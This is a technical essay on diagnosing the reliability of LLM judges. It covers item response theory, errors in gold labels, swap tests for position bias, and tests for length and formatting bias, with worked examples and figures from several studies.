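A judge that rates answers from 1 to 5 has four thresholds instead of one. Item response theory, developed to analyze exams, can estimate these thresholds separately from the judge's discrimination. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied one of its models to seven judges. In this model, the probability that an answer receives a score of at least k is

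P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the answer, and β_k is the quality at which the judge is equally likely to give a score of at least k or a score below k. A severe judge has high values of β. α is the judge's discrimination. If α is 2, an answer one unit above β_k scores at least k 88% of the time, and an answer one unit below does so 12% of the time. If α is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%.

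The model isn't given the true quality of the answers, so it infers θ from the judge's own ratings under four versions of the prompt (the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms). A judge that rated answers purely by length would be consistent across all four, so it could get a high α even though θ would then reflect length. Choi and colleagues therefore compare the inferred qualities with human ratings in a second stage. α measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones only when θ comes from gold labels or something equally trustworthy.

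Before the second stage, a judge must have a "marginal reliability" of at least 0.7. Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty in the estimates. Choi and colleagues interpret a lower value as a sign that the model lacks the basic ability to judge.

Zhu objects that this figure, like KR-20, depends on how varied the answers are. If the uncertainty is 0.3 and the qualities have a variance of 1, the reliability is 1/1.3, or 0.77. On a more uniform set of answers with a variance of 0.5, it is 0.5/0.8, or 0.63, so the same judge meets the cutoff on the first set but not on the second. The objection seems right to the extent that the cutoff is meant to measure the judge's ability. A low value is still a sign that the ratings can't distinguish the answers in that test.

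Rasch models, a related family, estimate severity but assume that all raters discriminate equally well. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used one to compare nine language models with human raters of hate speech. The log-odds that a rater picks a response over the next milder one is

θ − δ − α − τ

where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is the difficulty of the survey question, α is now the rater's severity and τ is the threshold for that response. A rater with poor discrimination shows up as a poor fit to the model. Feature bias shows up when an extra term is needed for some kinds of comment.

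All nine models flagged hateful content more readily than the median human did. Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term for each combination of a model and the group a comment targeted, and 82 of the 126 terms were statistically significant. A single severity figure for each model would not show these differences between targeted groups. For example, every model had a lower threshold for comments targeting Muslims.

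The models also used the scale incorrectly on some questions. On the question about violence, the thresholds between responses were out of order, even though the models agreed with one another fairly well.

Judges can differ in severity without differing in their correlation with human scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian exam essays on a 1,000-point scale. Their correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 189 points below the human average to 30 points above it.

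Correcting a judge's severity took few labels. Shifting each judge's scores to match 10 human-scored essays cut its typical error from 191 points to 167 on average, and using 100 essays cut it only to 160. The remaining error came from disagreements about individual essays, which no constant shift can fix.

### When the gold labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the gold label as correct. Suppose a share e of the answers labeled bad are actually good. The judge passes these at its true-pass rate, so the measured false-pass rate is

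(1 − e)F + eH

A good judge suffers most from this, because its H is high and its F is low.

*TinyV* (2025) gives an idea of how large e can be. It found that more than 38% of the model answers a rule-based checker had marked wrong on math problems were correct. The most common causes of these errors were differences in language, format and notation. An excellent judge with H = 0.99 and F = 0.02 has a d′ of 4.4 and a c of −0.14. If 38% of the answers labelled wrong were correct, its measured F would be 0.39, its d′ 2.6 and its c −1.0. The judge would appear much weaker and very lenient, only because it recognizes correct answers that the checker missed.

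Expert labels can cause the same problem when bad answers are rare. Suppose 75 of 1,000 answers are bad, and experts mislabel 2% of each kind, good and bad. About 92 answers will carry a "bad" label, and 18 or 19 of those will be good. A perfect judge would have a measured F of 0.20.

Label errors are unlikely to explain Jain and colleagues' results, though. Even if a fifth of their "invalid" labels were wrong, the typical judge's F would still be about 0.70.

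Errors in the labels can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. If the gold labels come from a model similar to the judge, both models may accept the same wrong answers, and the judge's errors will count as correct verdicts.

Noise in human scores can create a pattern that looks like bias. Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. But an essay with a very low human score is more likely than most to have been scored too low by chance, so part of this gap would appear even with a perfect judge.

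To avoid this, Sunkavalli used English essays that had each been scored by two people. The essays were sorted by one person's score, and the judges were compared with the other person's score. The judges still favored weak essays over strong ones on two of the four sets, but the pattern disappeared on the third and reversed on the fourth.

Two independent human labels for each answer also allow a judge to be compared with the agreement between humans, which is a more realistic standard than perfect agreement. On the English essays, the best judges' correlations with one human rater were between 0.51 and 0.69, depending on the set, while a second human's correlations with the same rater were between 0.62 and 0.77.

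Rechecking labels is worthwhile, but reviewing only the cases where the judge and the label disagree can only make the judge look better, because mistakes they share remain hidden. The review should also include a random sample of cases where they agree.

As Usami and colleagues note, more than one rating of a pair of answers can be defensible. Leaving out every disputed case avoids penalizing a judge for a reasonable opinion, but it also makes the test easier. For example, a judge might pass 90% of good answers and 15% of 160 clearly bad ones. It might also pass 80% of 40 disputed answers, which one expert called good and another called bad. Its d′ is 2.3 without the disputed answers and 1.9 if they count as bad. Reporting both figures shows how much of the judge's apparent weakness depends on how the experts settled their disagreements.

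## Testing for position preference

Measuring discrimination requires gold labels, but testing for position preference doesn't. Swapping the order of two answers can't change which one is better, so a judge that picks a different winner after the swap must be wrong at least once. The swap test has five steps:

1. Take pairs of answers from the judge's real task, about as close in quality as the pairs it will meet in use.
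2. Show the judge each pair in both orders, in separate calls, with the prompt and settings it will have in use.
3. Translate each verdict from a slot ("the first one") into the answer that was in that slot.
4. Count the pairs in which the same answer won twice, the first slot won twice, and the second slot won twice. If the judge can declare ties, also count the pairs with one tie and with two.
5. Rerun some of the pairs several times in each order, to see how often the verdict changes by chance.

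### Judges P and Q

Two hypothetical judges must always pick a winner, and both are right 70% of the time when the order of the answers is random. Judge P is weak, and is right 70% of the time whichever slot holds the better answer. Judge Q favors the first slot, so it is right 98% of the time when the better answer comes first but only 42% when it comes second.

A judge picks the first slot in both orders if it is right when the better answer is first and wrong when the better answer is second. If the errors in the two orders are independent, P does this on 21% of pairs (0.70 × 0.30) and Q on 57% (0.98 × 0.58).

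| Result of the swap test | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer wins twice | 49% | 41% |
| Worse answer wins twice | 9% | 1% |
| First slot wins twice | 21% | 57% |
| Second slot wins twice | 21% | 1% |

P flips on 42% of the pairs and Q on 58%, which isn't a dramatic difference. The direction of the flips distinguishes the judges much better, since P's are split evenly between the two slots and nearly all of Q's favor the first.

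The share of pairs in which the first slot wins twice, minus the share in which the second slot does, equals the judge's accuracy when the better answer is first minus its accuracy when the better answer is second. For Q, both differences are 56 points. The equality holds even if the errors aren't independent, so a checker can measure how much the slot affects accuracy without knowing which answers are better. Small tests can mislead, though. With 30 flips, the split has to be at least 21 to 9 to be significant at the 5% level.

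Q also discriminates better than P. If a first-slot pick counts as a "pass", H is how often a judge picks the first slot when the better answer is there, and F is how often it does so when the better answer is second. These rates give a d′ of 1.05 for P and 1.85 for Q. P has no preference for the first slot. Under the bell-curve model, Q would be right 82% of the time if its preference for that slot were removed.

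Many developers keep a verdict only if it stays the same after the swap. This leaves Q 97% accurate on 42% of the pairs and P 84% accurate on 58% of them. A common variant, which Soumik (2026) tested in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, turns every flip into a tie. The judge's score then depends on how ties count. If they count as misses, P scores 49% and Q scores 41%. If they get half credit, both judges return to 70%. Verdicts that stay the same are more likely to be right, but the swap leaves the other pairs undecided.

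The benefit of averaging over orders also depends on how biased the judge is. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested a related preference for scores listed at certain positions in a grading rubric. Reordering the rubric improved agreement with people only when the judge had a strong bias.

### The direction of flips in real judges

*Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 judges on more than 100,000 comparisons and reports two measures from the swap test. "Position consistency" is the share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders. "Preference fairness" runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first slot, to 1, for one that always picks the second.

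The formula for preference fairness looks complicated. It multiplies the number of flips in each direction by that direction's share of all flips, subtracts one product from the other, and rescales the result. But if f flips favor the first slot and s favor the second, the subtraction simplifies:

s × s/(s + f) − f × f/(s + f) = s − f

So preference fairness is the same difference as before with the sign reversed. It is 0 for P and −0.56 for Q.

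On MT-Bench, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 Turbo both had a position consistency of 0.70, meaning that each flipped on 30% of pairs when the answers were swapped. Their preference fairness was 0.22 and 0.06. Claude 3 Opus therefore chose the second slot in both orders on about 26% of pairs and the first slot in both orders on 4%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's figures were 18% and 12%. These are old models, and the direction of the preference could change with the task. GPT-4 was almost perfectly balanced on MT-Bench but leaned toward the first slot on DevBench, a set of software development tasks.

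The layout of the prompt can also reverse the direction of the preference. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved much like Q, picking the first slot twice on 52% of pairs and the second slot twice on 1%. When the article came after the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the slot next to the article.

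GPT-OSS-120b flipped on about a quarter of the pairs in both layouts. With the article last, the flips split almost evenly, with 11% of pairs favoring the first slot and 12% the second. With the article first, 19% favored the first slot and 6% the second. A checker who only counted flips would have missed this change, and one who tested only the article-last layout would have found hardly any preference.

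### Why close pairs produce more flips

A push toward one slot matters most when the evidence for either answer is weak. Suppose P and Q judge new pairs whose answers differ twice as much in quality, so d′ doubles for both judges, while Q's push toward the first slot stays the same. P now flips on 25% of pairs and Q on 24%. P's flips are still evenly split between the slots, and nearly all of Q's still favor the first. Flip rates measured on different sets of pairs are therefore a poor basis for comparing judges.

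Shi and colleagues found that judges became more consistent as the quality gap between the answers widened. Some of this relationship follows from how they defined the gap. They calculated it from the judges' own verdicts, as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, with each flip counted as half a win. A judge that flipped on every pair would therefore produce a win rate of exactly 50% and a gap of zero, however different the answers were.

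Usami and colleagues provide better evidence, using pairs of answers in which one met between one and five more requirements than the other. Llama-3.1-8B, which almost always chose by position when the answers were equally good, picked the better answer in 61% of calls when they differed by one requirement and in every call when they differed by five. Qwen2.5-14B picked the better answer every time, even when the difference was one requirement, although it also had trouble declaring ties between equal answers.

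Harder material doesn't make every judge flip more often. Norman and colleagues compared flip rates on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs are labeled for objective correctness. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 3.8% to 2.2%.

### Separating chance flips from positional ones

Some verdicts would have changed even without the swap. To find out how many, a checker can run the judge repeatedly on the same pair in the same order and compare the rate of disagreement with the rate after a swap. (Shuffling the order between runs, as Yagubyan did, would mix chance flips with positional ones.)

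Suppose P's and Q's errors are independent from run to run. Two runs of P in the same order disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of pairs. Two runs in opposite orders disagree just as often, so chance alone would produce P's flips. Two runs of Q in the same order disagree on 4% of pairs when the better answer is first and 49% when it is second, an average of 26%. Two runs of Q in opposite orders disagree on 58%, so the order must be responsible for many of its flips.

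Zarei and colleagues made this comparison on 50 of their articles, running each prompt three times with the summaries first:

| Judge | Verdicts that changed on a rerun | Pairs that flipped after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45–47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31–33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42–46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 21–26% |

Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's flips were due to the order. Chance could account for more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's flips, which were also evenly split in this layout, so it resembles P. Both checks are needed because a judge might favor the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. Its flips could then be as balanced as P's, but reruns in the same order would agree.

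Stable verdicts across repeated runs are not evidence that a judge ignores position. Shi and colleagues measured "repetition stability", the share of runs that give the most common verdict. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.95 on MT-Bench, yet swapping the answers changed 30% of its verdicts. Norman and colleagues found a similar gap for Qwen 3 8B. On MT-Bench, its self-consistency was 99.5%, but it flipped on 18.9% of the pairs when the answers were swapped. On JudgeBench, its self-consistency was 98.7%, and it flipped on 36.7%.

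Norman and colleagues also measure position bias directly, as how far the share of verdicts won by the first slot is from one half. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192 on MT-Bench. Minimax M2.7 flipped almost as often (18.1%) but scored only 0.020, and its verdicts varied more between identical runs, which again suggests that more of its flips were due to chance.

I trust the flip rates more than the bias scores. If Qwen 3 8B had always picked a winner, its bias score of 0.192 would imply flips on at least 38% of pairs, twice the observed rate. Ties may explain the mismatch, since MT-Bench allows them. If ties count in the total, a judge that has no slot preference but declares a tie 20% of the time will pick the first slot 40% of the time and get a bias score of 0.1.

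### Ties and one-sided verdicts

When a judge can declare a tie, a swap can have a result that is neither a full flip nor a consistent verdict. The judge may pick a winner in one order and declare a tie in the other. Usami and colleagues call this a "one-sided commit" and include it in a formula for false preferences, which are verdicts that pick a winner when the right verdict is a tie:

false-preference rate = same answer twice + same slot twice + ½ × one-sided

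The first two terms are shares of pairs in which both calls pick a winner. In a one-sided pair only one of the two calls does, so it counts half. The table applies the formula to the 60 pairs of equally good answers on which, as mentioned earlier, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B erred for different reasons:

| Judge | Same answer twice | Same slot twice | One-sided | Tie twice | False-preference rate |
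|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 25.8% |

For Qwen2.5-14B, the sum is (27 + 32 + 0.5)/60, or 99.2%. Qwen2.5-32B never preferred the same answer in both orders, and most of its false preferences occurred in only one order.

The 27 pairs in the content column are weak evidence of a preference for certain wording, because a judge that tossed a coin on every call would choose the same answer twice in about 30 of the 60 pairs and the same slot twice in the other 30. Qwen2.5-14B ran at temperature 0, which makes random variation between runs less likely, but only reruns could rule it out. Llama's count of 58 is too far from 30 to be explained by coin tosses.

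Allowing ties can make a judge look more or less consistent, depending on whether a switch between a win and a tie counts as a change. When Zarei and colleagues let GPT-5-mini declare ties, using a layout that put the article first, the share of pairs in which the same position won in both orders fell from 27.1% to 12.8%. But another 26.4% of pairs now had a winner in one order and a tie in the other, so the total share of changed verdicts rose to 39.2%. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, but allowing ties still raised its flips from 53.2% to 69.8% of pairs in the same layout, perhaps because the wording of the prompt had changed.

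### Errors that survive the swap

P's errors were independent, so the swap exposed many of them. Suppose instead that the errors depend on the content: on 30% of pairs, the judge misreads something, such as a step in a proof, and prefers the worse answer in either order. Its verdicts never change with the order, so it passes the swap test perfectly while still being wrong 30% of the time. Keeping only the verdicts that stay the same after the swap removes none of these errors. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of averaging verdicts over different orders, likewise warns that low disagreement between orders doesn't guarantee accuracy.

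With gold labels, it's easy to work out how many errors survive. Every flipped pair is wrong in exactly one of its two orders, so for a judge that always picks a winner,

share of pairs wrong in both orders = error rate − ½ × flip rate

This is 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 for the independent version of P, as in the table, and the full 0.30 for the version whose errors persist.

Real judges make many errors that persist when the answers are swapped. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 disagreed with 18.8% of the labels but flipped on only 10.5% of the pairs. Ignoring ties, it was wrong in both orders on roughly 13.5% of pairs, which is more than two-thirds of its errors. Accurate judges tend to flip less, but a low flip rate alone isn't enough to show that a judge is accurate.

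### The identical-answer test

Another test puts the same answer in both slots. The right verdict is a tie because the content gives the judge no reason to prefer either copy. Zheng and colleagues used this as a basic check in 2023, and their judges always declared a tie.

Usami and colleagues tested both for position preference and for the judge's ability to pick the better of two answers. They took 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that labels one answer to each question as better than the others. To test for position preference, they showed the judge two copies of the better answer. To test its ability to pick the better answer, they showed it that answer beside a worse one of similar length, in both orders. One prompt asked which answer was better overall. A stricter prompt told the judge to pick a winner only if one answer had a material advantage in quality.

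Qwen2.5-32B showed no preference on any of the 102 duplicates under either prompt. (With 102 items, the true rate could still be as high as 2.9%.) Its 204 verdicts on the pairs with a better answer were very different under the two prompts:

| Prompt | Picked the better answer | Declared a tie | Picked the worse answer | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 168 (82.4%) | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Strict | 120 (58.8%) | 67 | 16 | 1 |

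Under the strict prompt, the judge had no detected bias on the identical-answer test but picked the better answer only 58.8% of the time. Usami and colleagues counted ties as misses, and most of the misses were ties. When the judge did pick a winner, it was right 88% of the time. Whether 58.8% is a fair summary depends on how the system handles ties. A tie doesn't help if the system must choose one of the two answers, but it may be better than a wrong pick if it sends the pair to a person.

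A judge that shows no position preference can also choose poorly under the neutral prompt. In a larger study of 485 questions, Qwen3.5-35B again showed no preference on any duplicate, and it picked the better answer in 86% of all calls. But on questions that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions, it picked the better answer in only 91 of 154 calls (59%). Under the same prompt, gpt-oss-120b preferred one of two identical answers twice in 102 tries, but it picked the better answer in 89% of calls.

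A judge that shows no position preference on duplicates may still have one. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 ordinary duplicates, but chose by position on 58 of the 60 pairs that were equally good but worded differently. Noticing that two texts are identical is much easier than deciding that two different texts are equally good. Under the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B's success rate was 46% in one order and 72% in the other, so the duplicate test may have missed an order effect there too.

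I doubt Soumik's conclusion that position bias is now negligible. It rests on 50 pairs of identical answers, on which none of five judges favored a slot by more than 0.04. Norman and colleagues tested one of those judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 12.2% of MT-Bench pairs and 21.9% of JudgeBench pairs, even though its self-consistency was at least 94.9% on both.

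Including blank answers in the test can also exaggerate a problem. Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner in all 80 calls in which both answers were empty or contained only spaces. Adding these to the 40 ordinary duplicates gives a false-preference rate of 67%, even though the rate on actual text was zero. Blank answers test how the system handles missing input, so their results should be reported separately.

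## Testing for length and format preference

Unlike swapping the order of two answers, changing their length often changes which one is better. Longer answers tend to contain more of what a reader needs, so a judge that usually picks them may be accurate rather than biased.

Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare news summaries without controlling for length. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. A perfect judge would produce this figure if the longer summary was better 74% of the time. Judge C, which needs less evidence to pass a long answer, would produce it if all the summaries were equally good. (C's two thresholds are 0.91 standard deviations apart, so it picks the longer of two equally good answers with probability Φ(0.91/√2), or 74%.) Zarei and colleagues had no gold labels, so their result is consistent with either explanation.

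People also prefer longer answers. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, asked GPT-4 for concise and detailed answers and compared each with its ordinary answers. Human evaluators preferred the concise answers 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 16.0% and 65.8%, so GPT-4 favored detail about as much as people did.

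Four designs are meant to separate a judge's skill from its preference for length: adding words without adding content, comparing answers of equal length, removing needed content, and fitting a regression that includes both quality and length.

### Adding words without content

Padding makes an answer longer but no better, so a judge that switches to the padded answer has made an error. *BabelJudge* (2026) pads answers by repeating their sentences, which works in any language and certainly makes the answers worse. But a judge may reject obvious repetition and still favor fluent filler. In Hu and colleagues' study, GPT-4 marked down answers that were repeated three times, and GPT-4o-mini, as mentioned earlier, penalized obvious filler but favored empty clauses that sounded authoritative. Natural-sounding padding is closer to what judges encounter in practice, but an added explanation may help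 the reader.

Padding only a wrong answer avoids this problem, because the right answer remains better however useful the padding is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in one answer of each pair and then padded that answer to about twice its length. Their paper, *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, warns against rewriting pairs that people have ranked by preference. Those rankings partly reflect the original style and length, so the labels may be wrong after the rewrite.

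Their length score is the share of pairs that a judge gets right both with and without the padding. On 245 hard pairs, it ranged from 10.6% for GPT-4o-mini to 84.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge can also score low because it was wrong before the padding, and GPT-4o-mini was right on only about 27% of these pairs overall. (It did worse than a coin flip partly because the set consists of pairs that at least one of the seven judges got wrong.)

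The effect of length is easier to see next to the same score for a polished rewrite of about the original length:

| Judge | Right before and after polishing | Right before and after padding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.9% | 10.6% |

Llama must have been right on at least 73.9% of the original pairs. Padding therefore changed its verdict from right to wrong on at least 42% of those pairs, which is strong evidence of length bias. Padding hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy no more than polishing did.

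### Comparing answers of equal length

A judge can't use length to choose between two answers that are equally long. Zarei and colleagues had models rewrite their summaries until they met a word limit, which cut the average gap between winner and loser from 13 or 14 words to about one. The longer summary then won 57% of the time, down from 74%. An unbiased judge could also show a drop, because the limit left less room for extra facts, so the drop doesn't measure length bias alone.

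Hu and colleagues wrote reference answers in five length ranges and compared each answer with the reference in its own range. With lengths matched this way, the win rates from GPT-4's judgments were within about 1.1 points of those from human judgments. This is reassuring about GPT-4's verdicts on answers of similar length, but it doesn't show how GPT-4 handles answers of different lengths.

Matching answers by length is more useful for checking whether length explains one model's lead over another. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, compared models by their win rates against a common baseline. Three judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were about 43% shorter. When Ayyagari kept only the prompts on which a model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length, at least two of the judges put Opus ahead. Qwen3-Next-80B wrote longer answers than Qwen3-235B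 and also ranked above it, but it stayed ahead after matching, so length alone can't explain that lead. One weakness is that each model may keep a different set of prompts, and one set may be easier.

### Removing needed content

In a truncation test, the longer answer is better because the shorter one has lost something the reader needs. A judge that understands completeness should pick the longer answer, but so will a judge that merely likes length. The test therefore needs padding pairs beside it:

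| What the judge responds to | Padded or original? | Complete or truncated? |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | Padded | Complete |
| Completeness only | Tie or original | Complete |
| Both | Often padded | Complete |
| Neither | No consistent preference | No consistent preference |

Soumik ran both tests on five judges. For the padding test, Soumik instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to expand 50 answers without adding facts, which raised their average length from 64 to 178 words. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182. The preference score below is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

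| Judge | Preference for the longer version | Accuracy on truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did not prefer padded answers but nearly always picked the complete answer over the truncated one, which suggests that they recognized completeness. The results for the other three are harder to interpret. Soumik's abstract cites their high truncation accuracy as evidence that they weren't responding to length alone, but a judge that simply preferred longer answers would also have high accuracy on this test.

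The sizes of the two effects are more informative. The longer answer was about 2.8 times as long in the padding pairs and 2.7 times in the truncation pairs, so a judge that responded only to relative length should have favored it about equally in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference was +0.40 in the padding pairs and +1.00 in the truncation pairs, so content probably mattered. (The gap in words was larger in the truncation pairs, which may explain some of the difference.)

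The study has several weaknesses. In 16 of the 50 padding pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. If every verdict named a winner, the margin of error on the preference scores is about 0.27, so neither +0.24 nor −0.12 is clearly different from zero. The complete answer always came first in the truncation pairs, so a judge that favors the first slot would appear to prefer complete answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning moved GPT-4o's preference from −0.04 to +0.26, so the scores depend on the prompt as well as the model.

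Norman and colleagues reported near-zero verbosity scores, but they used ordinary MT-Bench answers and a different measure, so their scores don't necessarily conflict with these results.

Noticing that 60% of an answer is missing is also fairly easy, so a test with such large cuts can't show that a judge will catch small omissions. Li and colleagues tested judges on 30 pairs of answers in which one answer left out an important qualification. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of their seven judges overall, picked the better answer only 36.7% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B did so 56.7% of the time.

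### Regression on quality and length

With gold labels, a checker can use ordinary pairs of unequal length and estimate both effects at once. One suitable model is

P(judge picks the first answer) = Φ(βq + γl)

Here q is 1 if the first answer is better, −1 if the second is better and 0 if they are equally good, and l is 1 if the first answer is longer, −1 if the second is longer and 0 if they are the same length. β measures discrimination, and γ measures the effect of length when quality is equal. Judge C has β = 1.41 and γ = 0.64, while judge B, which is weak but neutral, has β = 0.74 and γ = 0.

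The result depends on how finely the labels measure quality. If the longer of two answers labeled equal is usually a little better, γ will partly measure the judge's skill. The data also need enough pairs in which the shorter answer is better. If quality and length have a correlation of r, estimating γ with the same precision takes roughly 1/(1 − r²) times as many pairs as it would if they were uncorrelated, or about five times as many when r is 0.9.

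The best-known regression of this kind has no quality labels. AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions on which a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modeled its verdicts as

log-odds of a win = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term represents the model's general strength against the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. The tanh function levels off, so once the length difference is large, increasing it further has little effect. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length.

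Asking the baseline model to be concise or verbose moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% before the correction, and between 41.9% and 51.6% after it. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

Without a quality label for each answer, the length term can include real differences in quality. Dubois and colleagues showed how a developer might exploit this by cutting a model's poor answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to their shortness. Doing this to GPT-4's answers gave a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-corrected rate of 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

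The correction estimates how often concise answers would win at equal length. It gave them a win rate of 35.2%, which is 5.6 points above the 29.6% that people gave them on length-matched pairs. Hu and colleagues object that the corrected rate is far above the 10.8% that people gave concise answers, but that 24.4-point gap comes from comparisons in which people saw the concise answers next to longer ones.

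### Markdown and plain prose

Format is easier than length to vary without changing the content. Soumik formatted 50 answers as both plain prose and markdown (headings, bullets and bold text) and showed the judges each pair in both orders. The preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

Some of the preference for markdown may be good judgment, since headings and lists can make technical answers easier to read. Claude's preference was +1.00 on mathematics and factual questions but zero on creative writing. To see what readers prefer, Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the pairs. The two picked markdown 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73–97% for the other judges. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, and with 60 votes the margin of error is at least 12 points. The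 evidence for bias is therefore much stronger for the judges near 97% than for the one at 73%.

### What the Bias Sensitivity Rate measures

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tests length, format and ten other cues with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. It starts with pairs of answers that people have ranked. For length and other style cues, Gemini 2.0 Flash adds the cue to the worse answer and removes it from the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compares the rewritten answers, and the benchmark keeps only the pairs where Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice matches the human ranking. For length, 291 of 500 pairs remained.

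The main measure is the Bias Sensitivity Rate (BSR), the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong when the cue is added. For length, the BSR was 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 30.5% for o4-mini and 73.8% for Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically to judge. For attractive formatting, the rates were 22.1%, 13.7% and 61.9%, respectively.

The paper counts only originally correct verdicts to separate bias from ordinary error, but this doesn't work if the errors are random. Suppose an unbiased judge is right 70% of the time and makes fresh errors on every run. Of 100 pairs, it gets 70 right on the first run, then gets 21 of those wrong on the second, whether or not the cue is present. Its BSR is 21/70, or 0.30.

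| Invented judge, 100 pairs | BSR | BSR on a plain rerun | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time, random errors | 0.30 | 0.30 | 21 | 21 |
| Coin-flipper | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25 | 25 |
| Right 70% of the time, repeatable errors, biased | 0.30 | 0 | 21 | 0 |

The first and third judges have the same BSR, but only the third is biased. If we rerun the original pairs and subtract from each judge's BSR the share of correct verdicts that turn wrong on the rerun, we get 0 for the first two judges and 0.30 for the third.

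Each judge needs its own rerun, because random variation differs greatly between models. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. Most verdicts never changed, but those that did differed between two runs 34–40% of the time, so the rerun should use the same pairs as the bias test.

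Rewriting an answer may also change a judge's verdict, even if the rewrite adds no cue. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes paraphrases that keep the meaning, which would be a stricter baseline than plain reruns.

A second check is to compare how many verdicts flip from right to wrong with how many flip from wrong to right. Random errors produce about equal numbers of each, while a cue that favors the worse answer should produce mostly right-to-wrong flips. JudgeBiasBench reports both counts, pooled over all twelve cues and 4,504 pairs. The last column gives the net loss of accuracy, which is the difference between the two counts as a share of all pairs.

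| Judge | BSR | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 points |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 12.4% | 437 | 340 | 2.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 444 | 222 | 4.9 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 2.1 points |

DeepSeek-R1 has a slightly lower BSR than Kimi-K2 but loses more than twice as much accuracy. But the net loss can understate bias because cues that push a judge in opposite directions cancel out when pooled. It's better to count the flips for each cue separately. The benchmark's filter may also keep more rewritten pairs that are easier than the originals, which would add wrong-to-right flips.

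### False passes among long and short answers

The basic check for a pass-or-fail judge is to compute F and H separately for long and short answers, which is the check that revealed judge C's bias. It's best to classify each answer as long or short relative to other answers to the same question. Otherwise the long answers may mostly come from harder questions.

When F is higher for long answers, H helps distinguish leniency from weak discrimination. Judge C's H is also higher for long answers (97%, against 83% for short ones), as expected if its threshold is lower for them. If C passed only 70% of the good long answers, its d′ for them would be 0.65 instead of 2.0, and the main problem would be weak discrimination.

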